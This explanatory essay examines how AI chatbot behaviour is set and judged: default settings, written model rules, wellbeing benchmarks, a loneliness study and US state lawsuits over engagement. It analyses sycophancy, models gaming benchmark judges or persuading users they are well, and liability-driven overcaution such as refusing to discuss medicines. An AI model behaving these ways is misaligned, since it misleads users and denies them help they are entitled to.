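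OpenAI still decides what people get if they choose nothing. If 10% of 500 million users changed their settings, 450 million would keep the company's choice. According to its release notes, OpenAI made the default personality more conversational in January 2026 and more measured in February. In March it cut back on teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…". Some of these changes were probably improvements, but users who had never opened the settings menu got all of them.

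The company also controls the range of options. From September 2025, ChatGPT could move a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model even if the user had selected GPT-4o. This may well have protected people in distress, but it meant users weren't guaranteed the model they chose. A setting can also change while its name stays the same. In January 2026 OpenAI reduced the default thinking time of GPT-5.2 because users preferred faster answers. It accidentally reduced the "Extended" setting too, so people who had chosen longer thinking got less of it for 25 days.

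The settings also give users no say in how OpenAI judges success. A user can choose a candid chatbot but can't tell the company to count a visit as a success only if the advice was sound. If OpenAI chose which personalities to offer by how often people came back, the options themselves could be skewed towards those that people find hardest to stop using.

Users' style settings would be better evidence of what they want if OpenAI varied the default. It could randomly start some new users with a candid style and others with a friendly one, tell both groups how to switch, and see how many do. If 80% of each group kept the style they started with, their settings would mostly reflect the default, and low use of an option would be weak evidence that people don't want it.

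## Written rules, wellbeing measures and the law as other sources of criteria

ChatGPT's users can choose a friendlier tone but not what OpenAI counts as success. Staff at AI companies have tried to set that standard by writing rules for how models should behave, researchers by building tests of whether answers help people live well, and American states by going to court. These standards matter only if they change how a developer trains a model or whether the developer releases it.

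### Rules that developers write for their own models

OpenAI calls its behaviour specification the Model Spec and revises it from time to time. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Both companies discourage flattery and dependence, but in somewhat different ways.

| Subject | OpenAI's Model Spec (late 2025) | Anthropic's constitution (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
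| Flattery | The model should help users rather than flatter them, and its factual answers should not change to suit their opinions | Claude should not flatter or be sycophantic |
| Dependence | The model should support users' ties with other people and not encourage isolation or emotional reliance | Reliance is fine if the person would approve of it on reflection, and Claude should help people who lean on it emotionally to find other support |
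| Engagement | The model should not pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal of its own | Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, by doing people good |

Anthropic judges a person's reliance on Claude by whether they would approve of it on reflection. Kleinberg and colleagues similarly distinguished between a user's impulsive and reflective sides. A shop owner who asks for a spreadsheet formula probably doesn't want a lesson, while a student who asks for the same formula may later regret not having learned to write it. Their requests can be worded identically, so Claude often has to guess which kind of person is asking.

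OpenAI's rule about revenue restricts the model's goals, but not how OpenAI chooses between models. The GPT-4o version that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 could win its A/B test without having any goal of keeping people talking, as long as its behavior brought them back. A model can therefore follow the rule fully and still be released because users returned to it more often.

Developers apply written rules to a model through training or testing. OpenAI considers agreement with its published rules, among other things, when it designs reward signals. Anthropic uses its constitution to produce training data, partly by having Claude write and rank answers in light of it. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic technique, in which a model criticises its own answers against written principles and developers train it on the results. This is much cheaper than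 hiring raters, but if the model misinterprets a principle, the training data will contain the same error.

A rule can also exist without any test behind it, as the Model Spec's rule against sycophancy did in April 2025.

Because the rules are public, outsiders can check whether models follow them. SpecEval, an automated audit from 2025, divided developers' guidelines into more than 100 statements, generated prompts to test each one and had AI models judge the answers. Across 16 models from six developers, it found compliance gaps of up to 20%. In the same year, another team, which included Anthropic staff, wrote scenarios that forced models to choose between two values, such as a company's profits and fairness to its customers. Twelve leading models diverged strongly in more than 70,000 of these scenarios. The researchers argue that such divergence often reveals a gap or contradiction in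 the specification, in which case more training on it wouldn't help.

These audits predate the models on sale at the end of 2026. They are better suited to detecting flattery than dependence, because a judge can recognise flattery in a single answer but may not be able to tell from any of a person's conversations whether a chatbot has weakened their ties with other people.

### The Flourishing AI Benchmark

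A specification states how a model should behave, while a wellbeing benchmark tries to score how much its answers would help. Hilliard and colleagues built the Flourishing AI Benchmark for Gloo, a technology company that works with religious organisations. It has 1,229 questions on seven dimensions of flourishing. According to the paper, about 69% have fixed answers, mostly from existing exams, and the rest ask for advice in realistic situations.

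AI judges play an expert in each dimension and grade the advice by answering 25 weighted yes-or-no questions, such as whether the response is actionable. A perfect answer earns 32.5 points and one that promotes harmful behaviour loses 100, so one serious fault reduces an answer's score to zero. Judges for other dimensions also grade any part of an answer that touches on their subject. For example, the relationships judge assesses advice to discuss retirement savings with family.

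Each dimension therefore has three scores, for factual questions ($O$), advice on that dimension ($S$) and relevant remarks in answers about other dimensions ($T$). The benchmark combines them with geometric means:

$$D = (O \times S \times T)^{1/3}, \qquad F = (D_1 \times D_2 \times \dots \times D_7)^{1/7}$$

where $D$ is the score for one dimension and $F$ is the overall score. On character, GPT-4o mini scored 6, 85 and 82. An ordinary average would be 58, but the geometric mean is about 35. The 6 comes from multiple-choice questions about moral scenarios with four options each, so random guessing should score about 25. A result that far below chance suggests a problem with the format of the questions at least as much as a problem with the model's character.

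OpenAI's o3 had the highest overall score, 72. It scored 88 on finances and 43 on faith, and would have scored 78 without the faith dimension. No model reached 90, the researchers' threshold for strong alignment with flourishing, which they call somewhat arbitrary. One of the judges was also an OpenAI model, and Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge that it might favour related models, but say that research on this is mixed.

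A judge gives the minimum score both to harmful advice and to answers that are useless because they defer to someone else or don't address the question. This discourages empty replies, but it could also discourage a model from sending someone to a doctor when that is the best advice. The researchers say they don't test whether a model recognises when to defer to a human expert, so a model could score well on flourishing while encouraging more trust than it deserves.

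Gloo's researchers later revised the benchmark and cut it to 807 questions, after a panel of experts found an imbalance between dimensions and too many fixed-answer questions on faith and character. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (Skytland, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) reports results on the revised benchmark and on a second version with the same questions but Christian grading criteria. Five models appear in both papers under the same names.

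| Model | Original test | Revised test | Revised test, Christian criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72 | 84 | 67 |
| o4-mini | 66 | 78 | 62 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 59 | 74 | 56 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55 | 68 | 53 |
| GPT-4o mini | 53 | 65 | 51 |

All five models gained between 12 and 15 points when the test changed. Their ranking stayed the same, so the benchmark may be reasonable for comparing models. But a developer that promised to release only models scoring above 75 would have rejected o3 on the original test and accepted it on the revised one.

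### HumaneBench and ImpactBench

HumaneBench, published in late 2025 by Building Humane Technology, tests whether a model keeps protecting users when somebody tells it not to. The group gave 15 models about 800 scenarios, such as a teenager asking whether to skip meals to lose weight. Each model answered with its usual settings, with instructions to put wellbeing first, and with instructions to disregard it. The researchers checked some of the scores by hand and then relied on three AI judges. Every model did better when told to put wellbeing first, but roughly two thirds became actively harmful when told to disregard it.

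A deployer controls these instructions. If a company builds a companion app on someone else's model and tells the model to keep users talking, the model's good scores under its usual settings are weak evidence of how it will behave in the app.

Researchers at MIT's Media Lab, the University of Southern California and the University of California, Berkeley are building ImpactBench, which will include HumaneBench and other tests and use longer conversations. The project grew out of an MIT workshop in October 2025 with 80 experts from more than 40 institutions. Anyone can propose a test. To test for dependence, for example, a person would supply a definition, a few example messages and a description of how a good model should respond. A language model then writes variations, perhaps 20 from three examples, and people check that they still represent dependence. Simulated users talk with the models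 being tested, an AI judge scores the conversations, and human raters score the same conversations to check the judge.

The team plans to turn the results into labels, like those on food packaging, for parents, teachers and policymakers. It wants no single company to control the evaluation. The scores on the project's website are currently simulated for demonstration, so they are not evidence about any model.

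One of the project's quality standards is that a test should separate better models from worse ones, which the team checks by seeing whether later models score higher than earlier ones. This is sensible for mathematics, where newer models usually are better, but it could mislead the team about sycophancy. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 was more sycophantic than its predecessor, so a good test of sycophancy would have given it a lower score, and the team might have concluded that the test was faulty. The team could avoid this problem by using models that researchers have deliberately made more or less sycophantic, since the right order would then be known in advance.

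### What a month with ChatGPT showed

All these benchmarks grade what a model writes, but the study that OpenAI and MIT ran with 981 people measured how the participants were doing. The researchers asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal conversations, practical ones or a free choice of subject. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use (use that people find hard to control).

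At first, people who used a voice version seemed less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. This advantage shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness than open-ended ones, but tended to be associated with less dependence. Among heavy users, practical conversations were associated with more dependence. A developer that assumed only emotional conversations were risky would have missed this link.

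Heavy users had worse outcomes, including more loneliness, more dependence and less time with other people. The researchers randomly assigned the voice and the type of conversation but not the amount of use, so they couldn't tell whether heavy use was a cause or a result of these outcomes. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start doesn't fully solve this. If someone's relationship ends in the second week, she may become lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more, even if the chatbot has no effect on her loneliness.

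To measure the effect of heavy use, researchers would need to change the amount of use at random. They could set a daily limit for one group and none for another, and then calculate

$$\text{effect of each extra minute} = \frac{L_{\text{free}} - L_{\text{limited}}}{U_{\text{free}} - U_{\text{limited}}}$$

where $L$ is a group's average loneliness at the end and $U$ is its average daily use in minutes. In an invented example, people without a limit use the chatbot for 10 minutes a day longer and score 0.2 points higher on a loneliness scale, so each extra minute adds 0.02 points. The calculation assumes that the limit affects loneliness only by reducing use, which would be wrong if people found the limit itself upsetting.

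The study also had no group that went without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether using the chatbot for a month was better or worse than not using it. And few people become seriously dependent on a chatbot in four weeks. Still, the study shows that a developer can measure loneliness and dependence in a month-long experiment with about a thousand people.

### Whose idea of flourishing

A developer that wanted to use wellbeing measures would need to decide what counts as doing well. When Skytland and colleagues tested 20 models with their Christian criteria, the average score fell from 78 to 61. They attribute the fall to the criteria because the questions and scoring method were the same.

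| Dimension | Points lost under Christian criteria | Average score, general criteria | Average score, Christian criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 5 | 80 | 75 |
| Character | 10 | 66 | 56 |
| Relationships | 11 | 84 | 73 |
| Finances | 16 | 83 | 67 |
| Meaning | 19 | 74 | 55 |
| Happiness | 21 | 82 | 61 |
| Faith | 31 | 79 | 48 |

The ranking also changed. xAI's Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 tied for first under the general criteria with 85, but under the Christian criteria both scored 63 and Alibaba's Qwen3 led with 70.

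One question comes from someone struggling to forgive a close friend. A typical model suggests a journal, a therapist and time, and says that letting go of resentment often benefits the person who forgives. Skytland and colleagues score this answer low because it treats forgiveness as a way to feel better rather than as a moral duty. They prefer an answer that cites Scripture and suggests prayer and perhaps a pastor. They call the models' usual approach "Procedural Secularism", which means avoiding religious claims, putting individual autonomy first and using therapeutic language.

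Skytland and colleagues are right that the usual answer isn't neutral. Advising people to find purpose by examining their own values takes a view about where purpose comes from, and millions of people now get that advice by default. But the person in the example hadn't mentioned a religion, and an atheist or a Muslim might find the preferred answer much less helpful. Skytland and colleagues accept that models can give explicitly Christian answers when asked, so their results mostly concern what a model says to someone who hasn't stated their beliefs. They also blame the models' training, which they say puts broad acceptability first. That explanation is plausible, but grading answers alone can't establish it.

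A fairer test might include users who mention their faith, or their lack of one, and check whether the advice suits each user. The results also suggest that agreement would be easier on health, where the two sets of criteria differ by only 5 points, than on faith, where they differ by 31. A developer could therefore start measuring its system's effect on sleep or depression without first deciding where purpose comes from.

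Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, propose that people choose the criteria for themselves. They argue that most work on AI safety tries to prevent harm, and that a system can avoid every listed harm without doing anyone much good. They want developers to build systems that actively support flourishing and do so in a "pluralistic, polycentric, context-sensitive, and user-authored" way. "Polycentric" means that many legitimate bodies oversee the systems, rather than one company or government.

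They recognise that a system designed to improve people's lives can easily become paternalistic, especially if it hides its values and describes its nudges as kindness. Their answer is to require the user's consent. A system can legitimately hold her to her own long-term goals if she authorises it to, but a company that sets those goals for her is imposing them. They would also let people choose a system that simply follows instructions.

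Consent is harder to apply when a person's wishes conflict. Suppose a woman tells her chatbot in January to discourage her from working after ten at night. At eleven one night in March, she asks it to help with a presentation and tells it to forget the rule. She gave both instructions, and a company that earns more from longer use would have a reason to follow the second one.

### A flourishing score as a new target

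Once a developer trains a model to raise a flourishing score, the score becomes a proxy with the usual faults. The formula for the Flourishing AI Benchmark shows where the effort would go. If one dimension's score rises by a point, the overall score rises by about

$$\frac{F}{7D}$$

An extra point on faith would add 0.24 to o3's overall score, compared with 0.12 for an extra point on finances. A developer could therefore raise the score most by changing how the model talks about religion, whether or not its users wanted that.

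The model could also learn to write what the judges tend to reward. It might, for example, add a line about talking to one's family to every answer about money, even for users who have no family or whose family is the problem. Surveys of users are harder to manipulate, but a model could raise the scores by persuading people they are doing well without improving their lives. Records of sleep, or of how often people see their friends, would help detect this, but collecting them would intrude much more on users' privacy.

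None of these benchmarks can force a developer to act on a bad result. A court can.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. WUSF's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company and its chief executive of putting speed and profit ahead of safety, ignoring warnings from experts inside and outside the company, and releasing a product that causes behavioural addiction. Khaleej Times' *Florida sues OpenAI, CEO Altman over ChatGPT 'endangering kids, deceiving parents'* (2026) reports that the attorney general, James Uthmeier, wants $10,000 per violation and has spoken of billions of dollars in total. A billion dollars would require 100,000 violations, so the total depends heavily on what counts as a violation. Part of his evidence is a study of teenagers who used Character.AI, a competitor's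 product, which is weak evidence about ChatGPT. OpenAI replied that it has industry-leading protections for minors, including a system that estimates users' ages.

In September, Uthmeier asked the court for a temporary injunction. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) lists what he wants to prohibit, including letting ChatGPT seek engagement by prolonging conversations. That prohibition would turn a common success measure into a violation. It would also be difficult to apply, because OpenAI would need a test to distinguish a chatbot that prolongs a conversation for a good reason, such as to ask how long a headache has lasted, from one that may have no good reason, such as one that ends every answer by offering another story.

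Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states share lawyers and their complaints share large identical passages, but they filed separately, so nine state courts may have to consider many of the same claims. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its product safe when it was harmful. They also cite the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company tried to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*, reports that the states want court orders changing how ChatGPT works, as well as penalties and damages.

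*Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that ChatGPT has safeguards for teenagers and reminds people to take breaks. The company says nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it. That average is reassuring about most teenagers but not about the heaviest users. If 95% of teenagers spent 10 minutes a day on ChatGPT and 5% spent 100 minutes, the average would still be 14.5 minutes. OpenAI also wants policies that cover the whole industry rather than one company.

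Texas has since also sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that ChatGPT is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. California's November lawsuit is about the break-in at Hugging Face, not engagement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

All of these are allegations. In September a federal judge returned Florida's case to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*), but did not rule on whether the claims are true.

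In separate private suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a product and so can't be a defective one (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In late November it asked the court to dismiss amended versions of the suits (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). If OpenAI wins that argument, injured users will find it harder to sue over ChatGPT's design. The argument may have less effect on the states' consumer protection claims, because they depend heavily on what OpenAI told the public. The states link design to those public statements by alleging that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put vulnerable people at risk (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*).

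### What Meta agreed to change

The states' case against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, shows what such suits can achieve. The states accused Meta of using endless scrolling, notifications and personalised recommendations to keep children online. In August 2026, Meta settled for up to $18 billion, without a verdict or any admission of wrongdoing. Anadolu's *What will change for teens after Meta’s landmark settlement?* lists the main changes for users under 18:

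- a combined limit of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram, which parents can extend and which doesn't count direct messages
- no access to most features between midnight and 6 a.m.
- a pause after 15 minutes of continuous use, and reminders after 60 and 90 minutes in a day
- hidden "like" counts by default, and fewer notifications at night and during school hours

The agreement lets Meta keep personalised recommendations and targeted advertising, so its engineers can still choose whatever teenagers find hardest to put down, within a two-hour limit. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, told The Korea Times in *Time limits, midnight cutoff* (2026) that the agreement lets Meta define harm. He was more positive about the section on checking users' ages because it includes targets, measurement and independent tests. Meta has to meet specific goals for how often it mistakes a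 minor for an adult, and outside auditors will check whether it does.

That section is the best model for rules on chatbots. A daily limit on use is easy to enforce, but it would cut off a student revising for an exam as well as one who had stopped seeing friends. An audited target for a particular fault, such as how often a chatbot encourages a user's delusion, wouldn't restrict the student who was revising.

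About $5.3 billion of Meta's total payments depends partly on whether other large platforms adopt similar protections. Meta pays more if its rivals accept the same limits and less if they don't. Florida and New Mexico rejected the deal, according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*.

### Laws on companion chatbots

Legislators can set a standard before anyone has been hurt or a court has ruled. New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, requires companies to have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. Companies must also tell users that they are not talking to a person, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues.

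California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026, has similar rules on suicide. ImpactBench says the bill's supporters drew on its team's research into companion chatbots. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. People harmed when a company breaks the law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Legislators removed an early draft's ban on rewards at unpredictable intervals, which slot machines use to keep people playing.

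Both laws mostly require procedures and notices, which are easy to check. Neither limits how dependent users may become. If the average teenager spends under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, few will ever see a reminder, shown after three hours, that they are talking to a chatbot. Those who do see it are the most at risk, but after talking to a companion for that long they already know it is a chatbot.

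### How liability could stop a launch

Legal liability could turn a harm that a company merely records into a reason not to release a model. Suppose a more flattering version would earn a company an extra $50 million and harm 10,000 people. If $n$ is the number of people harmed, $c$ the chance that the company has to pay for each of them and $d$ the payment, the company loses money on the release when

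$$n \times c \times d > \text{extra income}$$

| Invented figures | Users sue individually | A state seeks penalties |
|---|---|---|
| People harmed | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance of paying for each | 1% | 70% |
| Payment for each | $200,000 | $10,000 |
| Expected cost | $20 million | $70 million |

Few people sue over loneliness or a lost friendship, so individual suits don't stop this launch even though each successful one is expensive. But a state can act for everyone at once, so the company's lawyers would want an estimate of $n$ before the release date, and someone would have to build a test to produce it.

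The effect would be uneven, because some harms are much easier to prove than others. Bernard and Hendrix note that the examples in the states' complaints focus on physical harm and things that can lead to it, such as dangerous medical advice and encouragement of suicide or delusions. Companies will probably build blocking tests for these first. A gradual loss of friendships is harder to prove because it has many possible causes, and even a study of 981 people couldn't establish that ChatGPT was one of them.

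Liability could also discourage useful behaviour. A company that fears being blamed for a suicide might have its chatbot recite a helpline number and end the conversation, leaving a frightened person with nobody to talk to at night. The chatbot might also refuse to discuss medicines at all, although many people have no doctor they can easily ask.

Another problem with deception claims is that companies face them when a product falls short of what was promised, so a company can reduce its risk by promising less. If a developer publishes detailed rules against flattery, lawyers can quote them when its model flatters someone. Internal research carries a similar risk. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states cite whistleblowers and other internal critics to argue that OpenAI should have known about the dangers. A cautious executive at another company might decide it is safer not to investigate.

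A law could reduce that risk by requiring every large developer to test for dependence and publish the results, so that no company would make itself easier to sue by choosing to test. It could also give some legal protection to developers that find a fault, report it and fix it promptly. Regulators would have to choose the test and revise it as developers learned how to pass it.
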